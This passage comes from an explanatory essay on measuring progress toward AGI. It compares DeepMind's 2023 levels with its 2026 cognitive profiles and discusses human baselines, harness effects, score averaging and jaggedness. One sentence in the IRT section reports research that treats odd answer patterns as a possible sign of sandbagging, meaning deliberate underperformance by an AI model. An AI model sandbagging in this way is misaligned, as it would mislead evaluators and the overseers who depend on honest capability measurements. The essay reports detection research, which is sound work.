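P(correct) = c + (1 - c)/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

With four possible answers, c might be 0.25, which would raise the chance that the weaker test-taker in the example gets the puzzle right from 18% to 39%. The extra parameter isn't always worth adding. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, though they scored free responses, which leave less room for guessing.

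A more serious difficulty is that IRT needs many test-takers, and there are few AI models compared with people who sit a school exam. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups and fitted the formula to each. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the 25 most discriminating questions in the first group kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. Extra statistical constraints raised this to 68%.

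DeepMind's large human sample could solve this problem by supplying the estimates of difficulty and discrimination, but the difficulty estimates would describe how hard the questions are for people. The formula gives each question the same difficulty for every test-taker, so a single ability score would describe a jagged AI system badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones, as a possible sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When an AI system is compared with people, the same pattern might just mean that the system has different strengths.

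### How far to trust a score

Burnell and colleagues want testers to estimate the uncertainty of every score, whichever method they use. They name three main sources.

The first source of uncertainty is task quality. Unclear instructions can make a capable system look weak, and a narrow set of tasks can make a specialized one look broadly able. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by writing clearer instructions and more varied tasks.

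Construct validity is harder to fix. Leaked questions can undermine it, and a test may not measure the ability it is named for. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are both meant to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed how scores varied together, the two fell into different groups, with Do-Not-Answer alongside a test of truthfulness and AdvBench alongside one about harm in health-related contexts. Two tests of "attention" could likewise measure different things.

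Some evidence supports Morris and colleagues' warning about giving machines tests designed for people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately consistent when the researchers varied the wording, but they didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behavior. The tests measured attitudes rather than abilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about tests of memory or planning.

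The third source is randomness. A generative AI system can give different answers to the same question, and Burnell and colleagues say that the variation is particularly large in complex tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a system has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A single attempt will show only a success or a failure, and neither describes the system well. Even with ten attempts, the measured success rate could easily be 50% or 70%. More attempts would narrow this range, but they would not improve construct validity, which is whether the task measures the intended ability.

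Small errors can also become large when testers turn scores into percentiles. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A system that scores 60 is at the 50th percentile, and one that scores 63 is at about the 62nd. Near the top, where few people score, the same three points would move a system only from about the 98th percentile to the 99th. Testers therefore need to be especially careful when comparing systems near the human median.

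### Three hypothetical profiles

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. The first is below the human median on at least one faculty, and they expect it to struggle in some real situations even if it is outstanding at everything else. The second is above the median on all ten, and they expect it to do well in many situations.

In the paper's text, the third system scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, but in the figure caption it outperforms the sample maximum, meaning it beats every person in the sample on every faculty.

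Burnell and colleagues explain in a footnote that they prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate. Matching or beating the maximum would be a somewhat stronger test, but the highest score depends on one person, and a different sample might include someone much better or nobody as good. The 99th percentile depends less on any individual. Even so, no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, and Burnell and colleagues say that a result like the third profile would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

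The human sample and the three systems in the figure are all imaginary, and Burnell and colleagues standardized the sample's scores for illustration.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already used a rival scheme to score real models. It also divided general intelligence into ten areas, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, and adapted tests designed for people to compare models with a well-educated adult. It gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 57%, and found that the models were strong in areas that depend on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories.

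Burnell and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues' work as one of several attempts to measure progress toward AGI. They object that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own protocol sets a stricter standard for those comparisons by requiring a large sample of people to take the same tests. But critics can already check Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, while they can't judge the DeepMind protocol in the same way until someone completes it for a real system.

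## Whom the machine is compared with

DeepMind's 2026 protocol requires recruiting people to take the tests, and the two papers call for different people. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues noted that Legg's early description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, did not specify which people. They chose to compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, they would rank a system's English writing only against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

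Burnell and colleagues instead want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They restrict the sample to educated adults because real situations often require knowledge and abilities that develop fully only in adulthood, typically with the help of formal education. They don't say which country or countries the sample should represent.

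### A worked example

In a made-up example, 1,000 adults take a programming test, and the 50 who can program all outscore the other 950.

| What the system does | People it beats | Percentile among all 1,000 | Percentile among the 50 programmers | 2023 level for this skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats every non-programmer and no programmer | 950 | 95th | 0 | Emerging |
| Matches the median programmer | 975 | 97.5th | 50th | Competent |
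| Beats 40 programmers | 990 | 99th | 80th | Competent |
| Beats 45 programmers | 995 | 99.5th | 90th | Expert |

On this test, a system could reach the 95th percentile and still be worse than every programmer. Most of the other 950 people can't program at all, so beating them takes little skill. The same problem affects the strongest of Burnell and colleagues' hypothetical profiles, in which a system reaches the 99th percentile. Here, a system at that level could still lose to ten of the 50 programmers, too many for it to qualify as Expert in the 2023 scheme.

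If everyone with a skill outscores everyone without it, the two percentiles are related as follows:

percentile among all adults = 100 × (1 - s) + s × q

Here s is the share of adults who have the skill, and q is the system's percentile among them. When s is 0.05, all programmers fall within the top five points of the general scale. When nearly everyone has the skill, the two percentiles are almost equal. If 980 of the 1,000 adults can read a newspaper, a system that matches the median reader is at the 50th percentile of readers and the 51st of all adults.

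However, a cognitive profile wouldn't contain a programming percentile, because it reports whole faculties. Burnell and colleagues put understanding code under perception, writing it under generation, knowledge of coding under memory and devising algorithms under problem solving. A system that writes and speaks well could therefore get a high percentile for generation even if its code is mediocre.

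### Skilled adults or a fixed sample

The argument for comparing machines with skilled adults is that skilled adults do most skilled work. An employer considering an AI system to write software wants to know how it compares with programmers, who would otherwise do the job, rather than with randomly chosen adults. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, used this kind of human baseline, matching experts to questions in their own fields.

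But skilled people can be hard to identify. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 young women to read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Most were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Those who said they had expertise in English language got 68.5% right and those who didn't got 69.0%, so self-declared expertise was a poor guide to skill. Seven local students with good results in linguistics averaged 80.8%, although English was not their first language. With so few students, their higher score could be due to chance. A system that scored 75% would beat the self-declared experts' average but not the students'.

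The definition of "skilled" can also change a system's percentile. Suppose 50 of the non-programmers in the worked example have taken a short course, and a tester counts them as programmers. The system that matched the median programmer still beats 975 of the 1,000 adults, but it now beats 75 of 100 programmers instead of 25 of 50, so it moves from the 50th percentile of programmers to the 75th without any improvement.

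That stability is the main advantage of the 2026 sample. Testers can recruit one group for many tasks, and a 60th percentile in memory and a 60th percentile in reasoning both mean outscoring 60% of the same people. "Competent" means different things for different skills. The median adult who can play chess may be a casual player, but the median adult who can do protein chemistry has probably had years of training.

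A broad sample is less useful for finding the limits of human ability. If only one adult in 10,000 has a particular level of talent, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including anyone that good. To learn whether a system is Superhuman, testers would have to look for the best people, which is easier in chess, where players have rankings, than in attention or metacognition.

Hartmann's results also show how much a sample's maximum can depend on one person. The highest human score was 95.7% and the second highest was 89.6%. The best language model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, just below the human maximum. If the woman with the highest score had not taken part, the model would have been almost five points above the maximum. She answered only 48 questions, so a single lucky guess would have added about two points to her score.

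### The quality of existing human baselines

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers often compare machines with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. They cite a 2025 review that found small samples, different questions for people and models, and results with no estimate of uncertainty.

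The word "human" can mean very different groups even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, compares AI systems with 486 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, 106 Prolific participants on AI GameStore, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree on Baby Vision. In a sample of 16, each person accounts for more than six percentile points, so testers couldn't tell a system at the 95th percentile from one at the 99th.

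The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one of the more careful studies of human performance. Its 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a test centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

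The designers set the baseline for a level by ranking only the people who finished it, by how few actions they used, and taking the middle person. If four of the ten people tested finish a level, the baseline is the third most efficient of them, who did better than seven of the ten. This "median person" is therefore closer to the skilled adults of the 2023 scheme than to the representative adults of the 2026 one.

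momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that this method sets human performance at 100% by definition, without showing how the average person does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an estimate of 48% for the average tester on the public games. The scoring rule partly explains the low figure. It squares a player's efficiency, so someone who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% for that level, and an unfinished level scores zero.

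ARC Prize originally used the second-best person on each level as its human baseline. According to *ARC-AGI-3 human baseline now means median, not outlier*, a post on the developer site DEV, it switched to the median because this "reflects typical proficient human performance rather than outlier runs". "Proficient" is accurate because the median excludes everyone who failed.

Romero and colleagues would go further than DeepMind and compare AI systems with the whole world population. Nobody has tested a representative sample of that population, so they use language models to estimate how it would perform. They give a model a test question, one group's success rate on it, and descriptions of that group and of a larger population. The model then predicts the larger population's success rate.

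Romero and colleagues checked this method on data for which they already knew the true success rates. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for the smaller groups' unadjusted scores. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true success rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted scores. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the estimates worse on the test with more variation between countries, which is a bad sign for a method meant to apply worldwide.

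Testing people is expensive. At ARC Prize's minimum rate, a ten-hour set of tests would cost about $770 per person, or $770,000 for a sample of 1,000. Hartmann paid Prolific participants £15 an hour, and at that rate the same sample would cost £150,000. But some of the participants were inattentive, so Hartmann made a second comparison using only the higher-scoring half of those who had passed a basic check. This group averaged 78.5%. Selecting people by their scores removes those who weren't trying, but it also removes those who tried and found the task hard, which inflates the human baseline.

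*GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions in which a goal conflicts with a rule, used a better attention check. It included dummy questions with instructions to choose a particular answer, so a person could fail the check only by not reading. It collected 8,400 decisions, seven for each of 1,200 scenarios, and gave people the same instructions as the models.

Seven answers per scenario give a useful average, but DeepMind's percentiles require a score for each person on each faculty. Existing studies often divide the tasks among participants. ARC Prize's testers each attempted about nine games, for example, and Hartmann's participants each answered 48 of the 174 questions. DeepMind would need to have each person do enough tasks in all ten faculties, or use IRT to link the scores of people who took different tests.

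Better reporting would at least let readers see these differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, what qualifications and how much time they had, and how the developers recruited them. It also asks them to report any important differences between the human and AI tests or, if there is no human baseline, to explain why.

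### Which tools to allow

Morris and colleagues left open whether the people who provide the human baseline should be allowed to use tools, including AI tools. They thought the answer might depend on the task. For instance, they would prefer to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person using modern driver-assistance technology, because that is what the car would replace.

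Burnell and colleagues' rule that people should have the same tools as the system is firmer. It makes the comparison fairer, but the test may still not measure the intended ability. If people could also search the web during the history quiz, the quiz would test searching instead of memory. Psychologists usually restrict tools for this reason, and Burnell and colleagues say testers will have to consider the problem separately for each test.

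Burnell and colleagues note that a system's tools may include other AI systems. If people were given the same tools, the baseline would measure people working with AI, and some participants might simply give the question to the AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should measure such partnerships, because comparing an AI alone with a person alone answers only one of the important questions. They would keep the solo tests as a cheap first check and add trials with real users for systems close to release. Those trials would measure how much an AI helps people, but they wouldn't place the AI itself at a percentile.

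Equal conditions are hard to arrange even when people have no AI help. In *Game2Player* (2026), 15 people played video games in real time, while the models could pause before every move. The people succeeded in 51.8% of tasks. *Game2Player* treats this rate as a reference for first-time players, not an upper limit. *DiG-bench* (2026) encouraged people to use pen and paper on its puzzle games. It recruited some of them from puzzle-solving communities, but used the results only to confirm that people could beat the games.

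ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and AI systems received the same instructions and the same list of possible actions. People still had an advantage, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. OpenAI found that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Whether these changes gave the model an extra tool or restored its memory is partly a matter of definition.

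### Why test the whole system

Burnell and colleagues give several reasons for testing the whole system and not just the model inside it. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not be separable. Even if testers could isolate the model, its score would not represent the product that people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of different but connected systems, so having several parts doesn't make a machine unusual.

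They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the harness contained a strategy suited to some games, and that its success was little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

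For this reason, the foundation originally kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard. It has since allowed general features that developers build for their own models. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced that the leaderboard would show results from both the standard harness and one that uses the developer's own memory management. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between models, while the developer's version is closer to the whole-system test that Burnell and colleagues want.

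ARC Prize also tried Astra in a more advanced harness that let it run code. Astra wrote programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Under Burnell and colleagues' rule, the people would have had a code interpreter too, but in a representative sample of adults, only those who could program would have gained much from it.

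## Most tasks or all ten faculties: how breadth is judged

Testers need a rule for turning many results into a judgement about breadth. Under the 2023 scheme, a general system earns a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. Under the 2026 framework, a significant weakness in any one of the ten faculties is evidence that the system is less general than a person.

Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They hesitate to set a rule such as 90%. But they write that a system which passes "the majority" of a benchmark at some level can be assumed to be general at that level, and a majority could be as little as 51%.

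"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether any tasks should be compulsory, but it seems to lean toward requiring learning, since it calls learning a key prerequisite for generality. Its reason is that developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use.

"Levels of AGI" also says that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. This is hard to reconcile with "most" because, taken literally, it lets a few ordinary failures outweigh hundreds of successes. The paper probably means that the failures have to be on typical tasks, since it dismisses failures on very specialized ones as irrelevant in practice.

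Burnell and colleagues judge breadth by faculty rather than by counting tasks. They say a system with a significant weakness in one faculty probably can't do some real tasks that most people can, and that lagging behind people in any faculty would show that it lacks the generality of human intelligence. This is stricter than the 2023 rule, but it makes sense for categories this broad, because a system that can't plan would struggle with almost any long project, whereas failing one task in twenty may do little harm. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to show how weakness in each faculty affects practical work. They also allow an exception within perception, since a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

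### A system that learns badly

Imagine a system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 20th in learning. It knows a great deal and reasons superbly, but four-fifths of adults would pick up the procedures of a new workplace better than it could. Its average percentile is still very high:

(9 × 99 + 20) ÷ 10 = 91.1

The cognitive profile would show nine scores near the top and one serious weakness. By Burnell and colleagues' standard, the system would lack human generality.

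The 2023 rating depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose each task tests one faculty, the required share is 90%, and the system has the same percentiles among skilled adults as in the general sample. If 10% of the tasks test learning, the system is Exceptional on the other 90% and qualifies as an Exceptional AGI. If 15% test learning, it is Exceptional on only 85% of the tasks. It then drops three grades to Emerging, because it is below the median on the learning tasks and so isn't Competent on 90% of the tasks either. If learning is compulsory, the system is Emerging in both cases.

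A steadier system, at the 60th percentile on every task, makes a useful comparison:

| Rule | Uneven system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 91.1 | 60 |
| 2023 scheme, 10% of tasks test learning | Exceptional | Competent |
| 2023 scheme, 15% of tasks test learning | Emerging | Competent |
| 2023 scheme, learning compulsory | Emerging | Competent |
| 2026 profile | Serious weakness in learning | Above the median on all ten |

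The uneven system is far ahead on average but behind on most of the other rules. More testing wouldn't settle which system is more general, because both sets of results are already known. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) makes this point about definitions of AGI as a whole. He compares the Levels of AGI with a score based on human psychology and with François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and concludes that the three measure different quantities. The uneven system would do badly by Chollet's definition despite its nine excellent scores.

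### The single averaged score

The psychological score in that comparison comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, which awards up to ten points in each of its ten areas:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
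| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the table is more useful for showing how the method works than for judging current AI. The total score more than doubled from one model to the other, with no progress in storing long-term memories. The ten-point cap on each area limits how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, since a model much better than GPT-5 at mathematics would earn no extra points. But a system could still reach 90% with a zero in one area.

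Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which they say would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. A model that can read a very long text at once can seem to remember a project because its users paste in the whole history each time, but this stops working when the history covers weeks or months.

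Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, comes even closer to DeepMind's position. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A pass mark that high also sets a minimum for each of the ten areas, because a system that loses fewer than five points in total must score more than five out of ten in every area.

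Burnell and colleagues object to the coverage and human comparisons in existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but not to averaging. The complaint about coverage is partly fair. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate area for attention, metacognition or social cognition, and they give planning one point in 100 and theory of mind two. But they include speed, which DeepMind leaves out of its faculties.

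The complaint about human comparisons is stronger, because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't give their whole set of tasks to a sample of people. They describe tasks that anyone can use to grade a system by hand, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. They don't seem to have replied to DeepMind publicly, but they had already conceded in their paper that their list of abilities is incomplete and that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They also defend using task descriptions instead of a fixed set of questions, because graders can then use the best tests available at the time.

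Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, does attack the averaging. He argues that a system shouldn't count as general if it fails completely at something essential, and he proposes a family of averages that can punish weakness more or less severely:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n areas. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For the uneven system's percentiles, the formula gives 91.1 when p is 1, 84.4 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), 71.0 when p is -1 (the harmonic mean) and 20 as p approaches minus infinity.

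Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of about zero. The 16% is not very meaningful, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, and Fourati gets a positive number only by replacing zeros with a tiny constant. His own measure, the average of M(p) over all values of p from -1 to 1, is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He points out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

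His formula still helps show how the rules differ. The total in *A Definition of AGI* corresponds to p = 1, while DeepMind's 2026 rule is close to using only the lowest score. The 2023 rule doesn't fit on this scale, because it counts how many tasks fall short of a level and ignores by how much. Choosing p is an empirical question, because the right value depends on how far strengths make up for weaknesses in the work people want done. Burnell and colleagues say this evidence is missing.

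### What a faculty score can hide

Averaging can also hide gaps within a single area. In auditory processing, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for recognizing speech, two-thirds of the marks for the quality of its voice, and zero for distinguishing the sounds within words, for rhythm and for musical judgement. Because those last three abilities carry only 30% of the weight, GPT-5 still scored six out of ten for the area, which looks like moderate ability in all five.

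DeepMind's faculties are broad enough for the same thing to happen. Suppose that each faculty consists of five equally weighted abilities and that the median person scores 60 on each of them and 60 overall. A system scores 95 on three of the abilities and 20 on the other two:

(95 + 95 + 95 + 20 + 20) ÷ 5 = 65

The system is above the median for the faculty. If it has the same pattern in all ten faculties, its cognitive profile will show no weakness, even though it does much worse than the median person on 40% of the abilities. If tasks were spread evenly over all the abilities, it would fail many ordinary ones.

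The 2023 rule is stricter in this case. If the same medians held for skilled adults, the system would be at least Competent on 60% of tasks, which is a majority but far below a very high percentage. Neither rule is always stricter, because the 2026 rule is more useful for detecting a weakness across a whole faculty, while the 2023 rule is more useful for detecting many small weaknesses spread across all of them.

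DeepMind could mostly fix this by publishing more detail. Its protocol already includes tasks aimed at specific abilities, so testers would have the data to report a score for each ability within a faculty. Those scores would still miss some unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer a prompt correctly but get it wrong after a small change in wording or formatting. A model like this can be very good on average and still be hard to use, since people can't tell when to trust it. Testers would have to try many versions of the same task to detect the problem.

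### Does beating ten medians mean matching half of people?

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty taken separately, but more than half the people in the sample will usually be better than the system on at least one faculty.

The people whom the system beats on memory aren't all the same people whom it beats on reasoning. Suppose that a system is exactly at the median on every faculty and that people's scores on different faculties are independent. The system beats half the sample on memory, half of that half on memory and reasoning together, and so on:

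(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

In a sample of 1,000 people, it would beat about one on all ten faculties. This figure and those that follow come from simple assumptions about how people's scores are related, not from DeepMind.

Independence is unrealistic, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. A more plausible assumption is that the scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. One way to get this pattern is to give each person a general component, G, that contributes to all ten scores, and a separate specific component, S, for each faculty:

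score on faculty i = G + Sᵢ

All eleven components are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. The median score on every faculty is then zero, so the system beats a person on all ten when G + Sᵢ is below zero for every i. That happens when -G is larger than all ten of the specific components. Since -G follows the same bell curve as they do, each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the largest:

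P(the system beats a person on all ten) = 1/11

The system would beat about 91 people in 1,000 on all ten faculties, which is far more than one but well short of half. The share would reach 50% only if people ranked in exactly the same order on every faculty.

By the same calculation, ten people in eleven would be below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with a profile like that as having "significant cognitive weaknesses", and by this standard most people have them too. Even with a much lower cut-off, many people would have a weakness. With correlations of 0.5, about six in ten would be in the bottom fifth for at least one faculty, so the uneven system's 20th percentile in learning is not unusual for a person. A workable version of the 2026 rule would need a threshold for how far below the median a score must be to count as a weakness.

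Their claim about the strongest profile is much better supported. If a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, at most 1% of people match or beat it on any one of them. Even if these were different people for each faculty, they would make up at most 10% of the sample, so the system beats at least 90% of people on every faculty. By the same reasoning, a system would have to be at the 95th percentile on all ten faculties to be certain of beating at least half the sample on every one.

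### Measuring jaggedness

Seven weeks before the cognitive framework appeared, DeepMind researchers proposed a way to measure unevenness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. People are uneven too, so the model is compared with a group of people rather than with perfect consistency. A model whose strengths and weaknesses matched theirs would count as smooth. Burnell and colleagues cite this report to explain why so many cognitive profiles are possible.

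The method starts by putting every result on a human scale:

z = (model's score - human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. The researchers limit z to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one very large strength doesn't outweigh everything else. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The standard deviation of that list is the model's jaggedness index, which is zero if the model has the same z on every task.

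They worked through an example with two of Google's models and two tests, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

| Model | z for mathematics | z for visual reasoning | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | -1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both and also smoother, because it improved more where its predecessor was weak. The researchers present these numbers only as an illustration, and the results here also depend on which people the models are compared with. The researchers treat the human average for mathematics as an expert average, but not the one for the visual puzzles. If the models were compared with all adults, both would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0.

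The choice of tests matters at least as much. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored more than 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, it scored about 20 times its predecessor's 0.43%, but still less than 10%. The model could therefore look strong or weak at this kind of puzzle depending on which version a tester included in the profile.

The index measures only unevenness, so it can't replace a measure of progress. A system at the 1st percentile on all ten faculties would have an index of zero, and so would one at the 99th. A single deep weakness also has a limited effect on the index. Converting the percentiles of the system that learns badly to z values gives it an index of about 0.95, which is lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A typical person would have an index of about 0.7 if faculties had correlations of 0.5, so the system would look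 only somewhat more uneven than a person. In the jaggedness report, Morris and colleagues therefore recommend using the index alongside other measures of AGI. They point out that a system can be at the human level on average without having a human pattern of abilities.

They also redefine a system's 2023 level as the "floor" of its general capability, with its particular strengths rising above it as spikes. This sounds stricter than the original rule, under which a system could keep its level while falling below it on a few tasks. At one point they describe AGI as a floor "across all skills", which is close to the position Burnell and colleagues took in March. But they also speak of valleys that lag behind the floor, so the floor may not be the lowest score. If it is, the system that learns badly would be an Emerging AGI no matter how few of the tasks tested learning.

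## Capabilities, not mechanisms, and the other 2023 principles

Morris and colleagues based their 2023 levels on six principles that they thought any definition of AGI should meet. Burnell and colleagues never mention these principles, but they didn't drop any of them outright:

| Principle in 2023 | What it means | What became of it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, not processes | Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it | Kept, though a few of the listed abilities conflict with it |
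| Generality and performance | Require both breadth and skill | Kept; ten percentiles cover both |
| Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones | Require abilities such as learning, but not a robot body | Changed; metacognition is a faculty, but motor control is also on the list |
| Potential, not deployment | Count a system as an AGI once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has released it | Kept in practice; tests of deployed systems are separate |
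| Ecological validity | Use realistic tasks that people value | Changed most; the tests should isolate particular abilities |
| The path to AGI, not a single endpoint | Describe the stages along the way | Kept as an aim, but without the levels |

### What a system does and how it does it

Under the principle of capabilities, an AGI doesn't have to be conscious, have feelings, or think or understand as people do. Morris and colleagues reached this position by considering three older ideas about machine intelligence.

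One was Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Morris and colleagues rejected the game as a test of AGI, partly because it often shows how easy people are to fool. But they agreed with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they preferred the second question because it is much easier to measure and matters more for AI's effects on the world.

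Morris and colleagues also considered "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind. They found this impractical as a criterion because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Finally, they looked at Gubrud's comparison of AI with the human brain. They concluded that an AGI probably doesn't need to work like a brain, because transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, perform well without learning the way humans do.

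Only the argument about transformers doesn't depend on what researchers can currently measure. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues say that progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may lead to measures of a system's processes. They say these measures may be relevant to future definitions of AGI.

Burnell and colleagues restate the principle in 2026. They say their taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish, is "agnostic to the underlying mechanisms", and doesn't prescribe any way of building AI. They cite the neuroscientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* separates what a system computes from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which adds up prices and gets the same total whether it uses decimal or binary numbers, gears or chips. Similarly, testers could score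 an AI system's plans without knowing how it produced them.

### Do human faculties bring mechanisms back in?

The ten faculties make this principle harder to keep. A critic could argue as follows:

1. The faculties come from theories of the human mind.
2. Those theories divide the mind partly by how it works, and not only by what it can do.
3. An AI system may get the same results in a different way.
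4. Tests of the faculties give a system less credit if it gets its results in a different way.

If all four claims are true, a cognitive profile partly measures how closely a system's workings resemble a person's.

The 2026 paper's faculties come from theories of the human mind, and its appendix shows that some of the divisions in those theories rest on evidence from people. Burnell and colleagues separate low-level perception, such as detecting edges, from high-level perception, such as recognizing objects, because there is evidence that the two can function separately in people. They also note that people's ability to learn skills can function separately from their ability to learn facts. People with amnesia, for example, can acquire a new skill even though they can't remember practising it. These are discoveries about human brains, and an AI system might have different divisions or none.

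*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives coding as an example of the same result reached in different ways. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory (memory for how to do things), while AI systems often write code by statistical pattern matching. A list of the abilities people need for coding could therefore be a poor guide to what a machine needs.

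The claim that the tests penalize different methods is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on how testers define each ability. Burnell and colleagues stick to their principle in their 2026 definition of memory, which doesn't penalize different methods. A system that keeps its memories in a text file can score as well as one that keeps them in its neural network, as long as it remembers equally well.

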